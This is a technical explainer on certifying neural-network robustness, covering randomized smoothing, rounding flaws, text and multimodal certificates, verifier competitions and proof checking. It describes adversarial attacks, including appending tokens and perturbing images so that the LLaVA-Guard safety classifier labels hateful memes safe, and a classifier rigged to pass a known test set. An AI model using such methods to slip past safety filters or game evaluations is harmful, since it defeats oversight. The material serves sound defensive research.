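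One solution is a Lipschitz constant for edits, which bounds how much a single edit can change the classifier's margin. If the margin is 1.0 and no edit can lower it by more than 0.3, then no three edits can change the prediction. Rocamora and colleagues built such certificates for convolutional text classifiers. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method works only for that design, and that its accuracy and guarantees are much lower than those of random smoothing.

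### Certifying a vote

Random smoothing, which most papers call randomized smoothing, turns any base classifier into a smoothed classifier without analyzing the network's internals. The smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer.

For images, the usual noise is Gaussian. The program adds to every pixel an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if a noisy copy gets class A with a probability of at least *p*, and *p* is above ½, then the smoothed classifier answers A for every input within the L2 distance

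R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It is 0 at *p* = 0.5, about 1 at 0.84, 2 at 0.977 and 3 at 0.9987.

The proof finds the worst possible base classifier. Among all classifiers that output A on a share *p* of the copies, the one that loses the most votes for A when the input moves has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. After a move of length *r*, its share of votes for A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ), which reaches ½ when *r* = *R*. Every other classifier that starts with share *p* keeps at least as many votes, so the result holds for any network, however large.

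Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) follows the common practice of classifying 100,000 noisy copies and computing a lower bound that exceeds *p* with probability at most 0.001. If 99,000 of the copies get class A, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ. The 0.001 applies to each image separately, so sampling error could produce up to ten false certificates on average among 10,000 certified images.

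Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because the lower bound on *p* stays below 1. At the same confidence level the limits are:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

More noise raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify. Voráček and Hein certified 500 CIFAR-10 photographs with ResNet-110, a network with 110 layers, at four noise levels. The table shows the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier got right and certified at each radius, with pixels between 0 and 1:

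| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 87.8% | 77.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 51.2% | 44.8% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 11.2% |

A radius of 0.5 allows each value to change by about 2.3 levels if the change is spread evenly. The certificate covers a continuous set, so it also holds for the stored images inside that set.

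The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it applies to the network as it actually runs, even if it is quantised. The rounding that caused problems for the verifiers in earlier sections is part of the base classifier here. The base classifier may even be random, as long as its answer on one copy doesn't depend on earlier inputs or answers. But the certificate applies only to the vote, so the user has to deploy the vote and not just the network. It also describes a vote over infinitely many copies. Near the edge of the ball, the true share may be barely above ½, and a real vote over 1,000 copies can then go either way.

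### How rounding can void the certificate

The theorem assumes that the noise is exactly Gaussian, but a computer rounds every noisy pixel. Voráček and Hein show that this can make a certificate badly wrong, and they illustrate the cause with a toy 8-bit floating-point format. In that format, 6.5 − 4.5 gives 2 and 6.5 − 4.25 gives 2.25. The format has no number between 4.25 and 4.5, so adding noise to 6.5 can never produce 2.125, although the format can store it. A noisy value therefore contains information about the original value, which a classifier can use.

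Their example has a single input *x* between 0 and 1. With *a* = 210/255, the base classifier answers 1 if (*x* − *a*) + *a* = *x* in floating point and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always answer 1. In floating point, the equality held for essentially all noisy copies of *a* but only 46% of noisy copies of 0, so the majority vote at 0 is class 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, a simple bound certifies a radius of 1.26 around *a*, and the standard bound certifies 1.9. Both certificates are wrong, because 0 is only 0.82 from *a* and gets a different class.

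The effect is stronger for images, because a classifier can run the test on every pixel value. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Voráček and Hein built a classifier of this kind and raised 512 of the 3,072 values by one level. This change, with an L2 length below 0.09, cut the share of copies that passed from almost 100% to at most 20%. The certified radius with σ = 1 was 3.81. Each value changes by a whole level, so restricting the claim to stored images doesn't help. They also built one classifier with perfect certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, each of which had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could attach such a classifier to an ordinary network so that it acts only near the images in a known test set.

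*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) searched for false certificates on an ordinary network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. The search moved each image to the edge of its certified ball and tried 1,000 nearby floating-point vectors. With heavy noise (σ = 7), this changed the vote's result for 21.11% of certified images when the vote used 100 noisy copies, and for 4.79% when it used 10,000.

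Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result and suspect it arose by chance. Near the edge the vote may be almost tied, and an attacker who repeats the vote up to 1,000 times will probably see the outcome flip by luck. The drop from 21.11% to 4.79% fits that explanation, because using more copies reduces sampling error but not rounding error. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the method's failure probability.

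Their results on linear classifiers don't have this weakness, because the exact radius for a linear classifier has a formula and needs no sampling. Their search broke certificates for up to 23.24% of digit images when they measured distances in ordinary floating point, but for at most 0.16% when they used a guaranteed upper bound on the distance. In the example they print, the adversarial image is inside the certified radius by a margin that appears only in the 13th decimal place. Computing the radius with outward-rounded intervals reduced the success rate of attacks on random linear classifiers to zero.

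Voráček and Hein's repair for smoothing is to put a rounding step in front of the network, so that it only ever receives whole pixel levels. The theorem applies to the rounding step and the network together, and the noise in the proof is still exactly Gaussian. The computer never has to add Gaussian noise, because it needs only the rounded result, which it can draw directly:

1. Calculate in high precision how likely each whole number is as the rounded noise for a pixel of value 0. This takes a few minutes and needs doing only once.
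2. Draw a random 64-bit integer for each pixel and look up which whole number it corresponds to.
3. Add the pixel's stored value. This is exact, because both numbers are integers.
4. Replace a result that falls outside a wide fixed range with the nearest value inside it.

The only remaining error comes from using 64 random bits instead of infinitely many. The probability that this affects even one pixel in 100,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph is below 0.000004. In the one-input example, the repaired method correctly certifies a radius of 0.6.

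On the CIFAR-10 network above, the certified shares differ from those of ordinary smoothing by at most 0.4 percentage points. Certification takes 9.87 seconds per image if the program reuses the same noise for all images, compared with 9.82 seconds for ordinary smoothing. It takes 31.7 seconds if the program draws fresh noise for each image. Reusing noise doesn't affect the guarantee for any single image, but failures on different images are no longer independent.

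The simple version of the repair requires integer inputs. For a real-valued input, the user can round it to a fine grid, certify the rounded point and subtract the distance between the input and the rounded point from the radius. For an input with 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 1/1000, this lowers the radius by at most 0.028.

### Masking words

Gaussian noise doesn't suit text. Some methods add it to the embeddings, but in the three-word language, replacing B with C moves the embedding by 3, so the certified radius σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*) would have to exceed 3 to cover that replacement. Huang and colleagues report that certificates in embedding space usually don't cover even one real edit.

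The tool RanMASK, from Zeng and colleagues, hides words instead. For a text of *n* words, it keeps *k* words chosen at random, replaces the others with a mask symbol, classifies the result, and repeats this many times. Suppose an attacker replaces *r* of the words with anything at all. If none of those *r* positions is among the *k* kept ones, the masked copy of the altered text is identical to that of the original, so the classifier gives the same answer. The probability of this is C(*n* − *r*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most

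Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k)

With *n* = 50 and *k* = 5, Δ is 0.10 for one changed word and 0.28 for three. If the majority class has a share above ½ + Δ, it still has more than half the votes after the attack. The share must therefore exceed 0.60 for one change and 0.78 for three. The choice of *k* matters a great deal:

| Words kept out of 50 | Share needed for one change | Share needed for three changes | Most changes a unanimous vote can survive |
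|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 56% | 24 |
| 5 | 60% | 78% | 6 |
| 10 | 70% | 99.6% | 3 |
| 25 | impossible | impossible | 0 |

Few classifiers can judge a review from one word in 50, so in practice the need for accuracy limits the radius. The same argument works for images if the program hides pixels and the attacker may change a limited number of them to any value. The proof doesn't depend on the size of a change, so it holds whether pixel values are real numbers or integers.

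For inputs made of zeros and ones, such as the malware features in an earlier section, the program can flip bits at random. If it flips each bit with probability 0.2 and the attacker changes one bit, a vote share of 0.95 can fall to 0.80 at worst, because copies in which that bit has its original value make up 80% of the vote before the attack but only 20% after it. *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing* (Wollschläger, Saxena et al., 2024) describes a version with separate flip probabilities for ones and zeros. Sparse data need this. If an app has 50 of 10,000 possible features, flipping a fifth of the zeros would add about 2,000 false features, which would far outnumber the real ones.

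### Insertions and deletions

The masking proof compares copies position by position, so it fails when an inserted word shifts the rest of the text. Deletion smoothing avoids this by removing each word with a probability *q* and closing the gaps. Suppose the correct class has a share *p* of the votes on the original text. Simple arguments limit how much an attacker can lower that share:

- **Inserting *r* words.** With probability *q*ʳ, the noise deletes all the inserted words, and what remains is an ordinary noisy copy of the original. The correct class therefore keeps a share of at least *q*ʳ·*p*.
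- **Deleting *r* words.** Viewed the other way round, the original is the altered text with *r* words inserted. By the same argument, the share of wrong votes on the original, 1 − *p*, is at least *q*ʳ times the share of wrong votes on the altered text. The wrong share after the attack is therefore at most (1 − *p*)/*q*ʳ.
- **Replacing *r* words.** This is a deletion followed by an insertion. Combining the two bounds leaves a share of at least *p* − (1 − *q*ʳ).

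With *q* = 0.9, the correct class needs a share above 0.69 for its prediction to hold under three insertions, 0.64 under three deletions and 0.77 under three replacements. The threshold for replacements is almost the same as for masking with one word in ten kept.

At a fixed deletion rate of 90%, a certificate can cover at most six replacements, because 0.9⁷ is below ½. The limit is the same for a 50-word review and a 1,000-word email, although the email would still be readable if the noise deleted more of it. AdaptDel therefore uses a higher rate for longer texts. If it deletes 90% of a 230-word email, leaving 23 words on average, it deletes 97.7% of a 1,000-word email, which also leaves 23 on average. The rate stays at 90% for texts shorter than 230 words.

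Under this rule, the attacker can change the deletion rate by changing the length, so the simple bounds no longer apply. Huang and colleagues instead look for the worst possible base classifier. They group the noisy copies by the number of words left, then assign correct votes first to the copies that lose the most probability under the attack, until the votes add up to the observed share. The result depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order. The program therefore checks each combination of the numbers of insertions, deletions and replacements, rather than every altered text. A variant, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number of words to keep for each range of lengths.

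They tested both on RoBERTa with four datasets, using 1,000 copies to choose the answer and 4,000 to certify it at a confidence level of 95%. Each cell gives the accuracy of the smoothed classifier and the average number of edits it can certify, counting wrong answers as zero:

| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Fixed rate of 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
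| Yelp reviews, five classes | 134 | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

The variable rate helps most where a few words are enough to recognise the class. Spam, unlike a five-star rating, is still recognisable after the noise removes almost all of the text. Huang and colleagues also count the texts that each certificate covers. For a typical spam email, the count rose from about 10³⁹ to 10⁷³ with AdaptDel+. These counts are less impressive than they sound because they include every word in the vocabulary at every changed position, and most of those texts are nonsense.

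The certified radius is far smaller than the changes that real attacks make. On film reviews, AdaptDel certifies about three edits in 231 words, whereas TextFooler changed about one word in six when it attacked BERT on film-review sentences. Smoothing still gives some protection beyond the certified radius. In a test on 200 IMDB reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of AdaptDel from 86.0% to 48.5%, and that of FreeLB, a classifier trained on adversarial examples without smoothing, from 94.0% to 10.0%. The attacks stopped after 3,000 queries or two hours, and reviews still classified correctly by then counted as robust, so a longer attack might lower accuracy further.

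### Certificates for large language models

Smoothing needs only the base classifier's outputs, so it works on a language model available only through a paid service. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ChatGPT-3.5. A language model ranks the words of a text by importance, and the method keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones. It then hides some of these at random and fills the gaps with synonyms from a dictionary and from nearby embeddings. It groups the resulting copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote over the classifier's outputs on those copies.

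With 1,000 copies per text, these are the average numbers of replaced words that each method reported as safe, with the word-ranking step added to the two older methods as well:

| Task | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| News topics (AG News) | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

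The CluCERT figures are not strictly certificates. Wang and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor representing how often the answer changes when a kept word has changed. They estimate this factor from the vote on the original text, using an independence assumption that may not hold under attack. The radius also applies to the shortened text, although the attacker edits the full text and may influence which words the ranking keeps.

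CluCERT's synonyms also break the masking proof, which requires the copies of the original and altered texts to be identical whenever the kept words are. CluCERT replaces each hidden word with a synonym, so if an attacker changes "good" to "bad", the copies of the altered text contain synonyms of "bad". The changed word then influences votes that the proof treats as unaffected. Keeping only the largest group also invalidates the usual confidence bound, which assumes independent draws.

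SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill the gaps based on the words still visible. This is slower (Wang and colleagues measured CluCERT as 6.8 times faster), but the bound still holds because the proof allows any processing that uses only the masked text, even if it fills the gaps badly.

CluCERT is a better practical defence than the older methods SelfDenoise and RanMASK. With the open model Vicuna as the base classifier, the attack TextBugger succeeded on 29.8% of AG News texts against CluCERT, 34.4% against SelfDenoise and 47.1% against RanMASK.

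### Changing an image and its text together

Some systems read an image and a text together, and an attacker can change both. Separate certificates for the image and the text do not guarantee robustness to such an attack. The image certificate assumes that the text is unchanged, and an image change at the edge of its radius may leave the vote so close that replacing a single word can change the result.

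Applying the bounds one after the other is valid. If the share is 0.95 and the program hides nine words in ten, one changed word can lower the share by 0.10, to 0.85. The Gaussian formula then gives an image radius of Φ⁻¹(0.85)·σ = 1.04σ. This radius is too pessimistic because the method combines the worst classifier for the text with a different worst classifier for the image.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, calculate the worst case for both changes at once. Their method orders all pairs of noisy text and noisy image by how much likelier the attack makes them. The worst classifier gives its correct votes to the pairs that lose the most probability. In the example, it places 0.10 of its votes on copies that show the changed word, which the attack removes completely. The other 0.85 lie among the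 copies that hide it, which make up 0.90 of the total. After an image change of length *r*, the share is

0.90 · Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.85/0.90) − r/σ)

This bound stays above ½ up to a radius of 1.45σ, compared with 1.64σ if the text cannot change. Other kinds of text noise give more groups of copies with different likelihood ratios, but the calculation still only requires finding one threshold, which takes less than a second.

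Delattre and colleagues first tried the method on census records that mix numbers with categories, using a linear classifier. When no categories changed, they could certify over 30% of the records up to an L2 distance of 1.9 in the standardised numbers. When two categories changed, they could certify no records beyond a distance of 0.75.

Their main test used LLaVA-Guard, which labels image-text pairs as safe or unsafe. They selected 400 pairs from a collection of hateful memes that the model labels unsafe, even though it labels the image and the text safe separately. The attacker tries to get the label "safe" by appending tokens to the text and changing the image within an L2 radius. Using 10,000 noisy copies per pair, they certified 38% of the pairs against three appended tokens combined with an image change of 0.5. They could certify almost none against five or more tokens.

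The comparison with separate certificates uses the 100 pairs on which at least one method could certify something. With one appended token, the joint certificate covered an average image radius of 3.76, compared with 3.99 for an image-only certificate. It covered an average of 3.07 appended tokens, compared with 3.26 for a text-only certificate. The joint certificate was much weaker when tokens could be replaced anywhere in the text, covering 0.33 replacements on average, compared with 1.02 for the text-only certificate.

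These numbers depend on an unusual voting rule. The system calls a pair unsafe if the share of "unsafe" votes is above 0.000046, instead of above one half. With 10,000 copies and a 99% confidence level, four "unsafe" votes are enough. This makes it hard for an attacker to hide an unsafe pair, but a few mistaken votes can also flag a harmless one. The certificate covers only "unsafe" answers, so it gives no guarantee against false alarms.

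### The number of model calls

Smoothing costs far more than a normal prediction. The studies above used these numbers of copies for each input:

| Method | Base classifier | Copies per certificate | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on whole levels | ResNet-110 | 100,000 | 9.9 seconds |
| AdaptDel | RoBERTa | 5,000 | 2 to 4 seconds |
| Hybrid | LLaVA-Guard | 10,000 | about 500 seconds |

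Certification can be done offline, once per test input, but the deployed system also has to take a vote on every input it receives. It can use fewer copies for this vote because it only has to identify the winner and can abstain when the vote is close. A faster version of the hybrid method took 44 seconds and lowered the average image radius from 2.07 to 1.55.

Deletion is faster than masking because it shortens the text. On the spam emails, AdaptDel took 4.1 seconds per email, while RanMASK, which keeps the mask symbols, took 13.9 seconds.

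Wollschläger and colleagues propose a quantum algorithm that needs quadratically fewer calls to the classifier to reach the same accuracy, so a few hundred could replace 100,000. The classifier must run on a quantum computer, so the algorithm can't be applied to the networks discussed here.

### Edits and meaning

A certificate for *r* edits covers all such edits, including those that should change the answer, such as replacing "good" with "bad". If one such word decides a review's sentiment and the classifier labels the review correctly, a certified radius of one word proves that the classifier mislabels the review when that word is replaced. Delattre and colleagues attribute their small radii for token replacement to this problem, since changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe. Huang and colleagues likewise describe edit distance as a "syntactic surrogate"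 for attacks that preserve meaning.

The objection is weaker for long texts and for classes that don't depend on a few words. A 228-word spam email is still spam after an attacker changes 12 words, so AdaptDel+'s result on that dataset describes a useful property. For short reviews, fixed word lists are better because they can exclude "bad" as a substitute for "good". Smoothing can also use such lists by replacing words with random synonyms, but those certificates don't cover inserted or deleted words.

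## Checking and reporting a result

Every method described so far ends by claiming either that a certain input fools the network or that no input in a certain set does. Both kinds of claim can be wrong. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it, but a proof gives no such input to run, so checking it takes more work.

### Checking a claimed attack

An attack program reports success on numbers in its own memory, using its own copy of the network. The tester should send the input through the system as a real user would:

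1. Save the altered input in the format that the system receives, such as an image file or plain text. This exposes pixel values between two levels and token sequences that no typed text produces.
2. Load the file in a fresh program and run the whole deployed pipeline, including any resizing, the normaliser, the number format and the tie-breaking rule. This exposes attacks that used the wrong normaliser, or that fool the original network but not its quantised copy.
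3. Run the unaltered input through the same pipeline. If that answer is already wrong, the attack achieved nothing.
4. Measure the distance between the two stored inputs. This exposes images that rounding pushed outside the radius. The subtraction needs signed integers, because 3 − 5 gives 254 in unsigned 8-bit arithmetic.
5. For text, ask people whether the correct label still applies.

Saving the input can introduce errors. In the 2026 verifier competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 errors by a new tool, Agate, far more than any other tool made. Its developer blamed the poor result partly on a last-minute bug in the code that processed counterexamples before submission.

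Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a claim on one machine but not on another. A tester should therefore record the hardware and the margin by which the wrong class outscores the correct one, and can continue the attack until that margin is larger than rounding could explain.

### How the competition judges counterexamples

The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer to a question, so a tool that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. If the input passes the organisers' check, any tool that reported a proof for the same question is wrong.

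A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an error loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. On the sentence classification questions, NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave 963 right answers and 86 wrong ones and ended with −3,270 points. The organisers convert the points for each set of questions into a score from 0 to 100, so NeuralSAT scored 0 on that set and its other scores were not reduced.

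Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly, which allowed the contradictions described in the second section. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 answers with and without a tolerance. The official ranking used no tolerance, and there were 62 errors. With a tolerance of one millionth there were 495, and each of the 433 additional errors was a reported proof contradicted by a newly accepted counterexample. SobolBox, which only samples the network, reported 382 of these proofs, and four ordinary verifiers reported the other 51. Some of those 51 may be correct in exact arithmetic, with margins too small for the check to detect.

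In 2026 Ladner and colleagues checked each counterexample as follows:

1. Ignore the output values that the tool submitted and keep only the input.
2. Check the input against the original input condition, with no tolerance.
3. Run the network on that input on a CPU with fixed software (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12).
4. Compare the result with the original output condition. If it meets the condition exactly, the label is "correct". If it misses by at most 0.0001, the label is "correct with tolerance". Otherwise the answer is an error.

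Both labels earn 10 points, but only a "correct" counterexample can overturn another tool's proof. The two-pixel network shows how narrow the differences are. Its margin reaches zero when the stored pixel values add up to 252.45:

| Sum of the submitted pixels | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 252.40 | −0.0002 | Correct, overturns proofs |
| 252.46 | 0.00004 | Correct with tolerance, leaves proofs standing |
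| 252.50 | 0.0002 | Error, costs 150 points |

Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but the separate label makes the conflict visible.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run itself uses floating point, so the label of a counterexample very close to the boundary may still depend on the details of the calculation. Using the same software for every check makes the decision reproducible, but the decision still depends on the implementation. Each team also chose its own machine, so the CPU was not the same for every tool. A tester who cares about one particular system can avoid much of this problem by using it as the reference.

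### Checking a claimed proof

The tester should first check that the file given to the verifier matches the intended input set and arithmetic. In the competition's format, a question describes a counterexample, and "proved" means that no input fits the description. If a mistake puts one pixel's lower limit above its upper limit, the set is empty, and a verifier will correctly "prove" any claim about it. A simple test is to enlarge the radius until the set contains a known adversarial example. If the verifier still reports a proof, either the file or the verifier is wrong.

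The next check is a strong attack on the deployed network, restricted to the inputs that the proof covers. If the attack succeeds even once, the claim is false for the system as it runs. The cause may be a bug in the verifier or a difference between the arithmetic used in the proof and in the deployed network. Running the same input in higher precision helps to tell which.

A second verifier can catch errors that an attack misses, but agreement is only reassuring if the two tools work independently. Comparing tools also fails when only one of them can settle a question. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question about vision transformers, and no participant found a counterexample. The organisers later found that the result was unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's 200 proofs on these questions in 2026 also went unchallenged, but they could still be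 wrong.

### Testing a verifier on hidden counterexamples

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test problems whose correct answer is known to be "violated", although ordinary attacks find no counterexample. They started from random points with random labels, using two classes and 10 to 75 inputs. For ten points per network, they chose a counterexample near a corner of the box around the point, changing every coordinate by at least 98% of the radius. They then trained the network to misclassify these planted counterexamples and to correctly classify every other point that a PGD attack proposed.

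These two aims conflict, so training needed two adjustments. Zhou and colleagues stopped rewarding the network once the wrong class led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the planted point easier to find. They also trained on the attack points from the last 300 rounds, because training only on the newest ones undid earlier progress. Afterwards they attacked every network with PGD, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks. They discarded the counterexamples these attacks found, which left 206 across 26 networks. On the two networks they examined closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point.

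Three of the verifiers they tested "proved" some of these false claims. The table shows the number of false proofs in the tools' activation-splitting modes, where they have one:

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | alpha-beta-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tanh activation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
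| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same questions because both calculate bounds with the library auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, when the window moved by a different amount. A user who ran one tool to confirm the other would have seen them agree on a false proof. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's failure is unknown, though its developers suspect its interaction with the solver Gurobi.

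PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false proofs, though neither could handle the transformers. Passing the test does not prove a verifier sound, because it may have run out of time on the hard questions. The planted points are real-valued, so to test a verifier that handles integer inputs, a user could train new networks by the same method with planted points on the integer grid.

The 2026 competition included 60 questions of this kind about two larger networks. SuperSimple's PGD attack found no counterexamples, while Vibecheck found 39 and alpha-beta-CROWN found 45. A failed PGD attack would therefore have been very weak evidence that a proof was correct here. The organisers also counted eight errors by NeuralSAT and one by alpha-beta-CROWN, but their table does not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples.

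### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also output a proof of its result for a separate program, called a proof checker, to examine. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) explains that verifiers are too complex to prove correct, but a checker can be small and simple enough. The user then has to trust only the checker.

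In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended the verifier Marabou to produce proofs that can be checked. If rounding leads Marabou to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning. The researchers note that a method for producing short proofs of every true claim would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory. In practice, proofs can be very large.

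*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) builds a proof from the cases that branch and bound already splits a claim into. The verifier records which ReLUs it fixed in each case. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then uses a solver to determine whether any case contains a counterexample.

The fourth section proved that the one-pixel network's output stays below 3 by splitting on unit 1. The written proof lists two cases, unit 1 active and unit 1 inactive, and the checker accepts it because neither case contains an output of 3 or more. Suppose a faulty verifier produced the same two cases as a proof that the output stays positive. In the active case, the solver would find the input 100.5, where the output is −0.5, and the checker would reject the proof.

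The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier. Duong and colleagues tested it on 400 true robustness claims about 16 ReLU networks with up to 3,920 units, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 claims, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. The new checker also accepts proofs from alpha-beta-CROWN, which were longer (a median of 180 cases, compared with 36 for NeuralSAT's best configuration) but left fewer ReLUs undecided in each case.

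The checker relies on Gurobi to solve each case, so a rounding error in Gurobi could make the checker accept a false proof. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers. The checker doesn't yet support residual networks. The proofs it accepts apply only to the network in exact arithmetic.

Shorter proofs would make checking more practical. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports average reductions of 37% to 82% in proof size and 30% to 88% in checking time. Yang, Tan and colleagues also work on results with certificates for binarised networks in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025). The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every claim a tool reports as true.

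### A report on 100 images

Suppose a tester examines 100 randomly chosen test images at a radius of a whole number of levels, and the results pass the checks above:

| Result | Images | Robust on the continuous box? | Robust on the integer grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved over the box | 60 | yes | yes |
| Integer counterexample | 25 | no | no |
| Real-valued counterexample only | 8 | no | unknown |
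| Undecided | 7 | unknown | unknown |

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed alteration. On the integer grid, it is at least 60% and at most 75%, because 25 of the 100 images certainly fail, including any that the network gets wrong without alteration. On the continuous box, it is between 60% and 67%.

The eight images with only real-valued counterexamples are unresolved, since nobody has found a storable image that fools the classifier or proved that none exists. If an integer search finds counterexamples for three of them and a verifier with integer inputs proves four others robust, the range on the grid narrows to 64–72%.

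The 60 proofs also need to hold in the deployed arithmetic. If the verifier assumed real arithmetic and the tester has no bound on the rounding error, the report should state that the 60% applies to the network computed in real arithmetic. If a bound exists but two proofs have margins too small to cover it, the lower limit falls to 58%.

These ranges describe only the 100 images. A 95% confidence interval for the population from which the tester drew them extends the range on the grid to about 50% to 83%. Giving the verifier more time narrows the gap due to undecided images, but reducing the sampling error requires more images.

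A report should state:

- the input set, with the distance measure, the radius in levels or edits, and whether it covers real-valued or only storable inputs;
- the exact network and preprocessing, the number format, software and hardware, and the rule for ties;
- the attack's settings and limits, and whether the tester counted successes after saving and reloading the inputs;
- the verifier's version, time limit, tolerances and assumed arithmetic, and any second tool or proof checker;
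- separate counts of proofs, integer counterexamples, real-valued counterexamples and undecided inputs;
- how the tester chose the inputs, and the failure probability of any statistical certificate.
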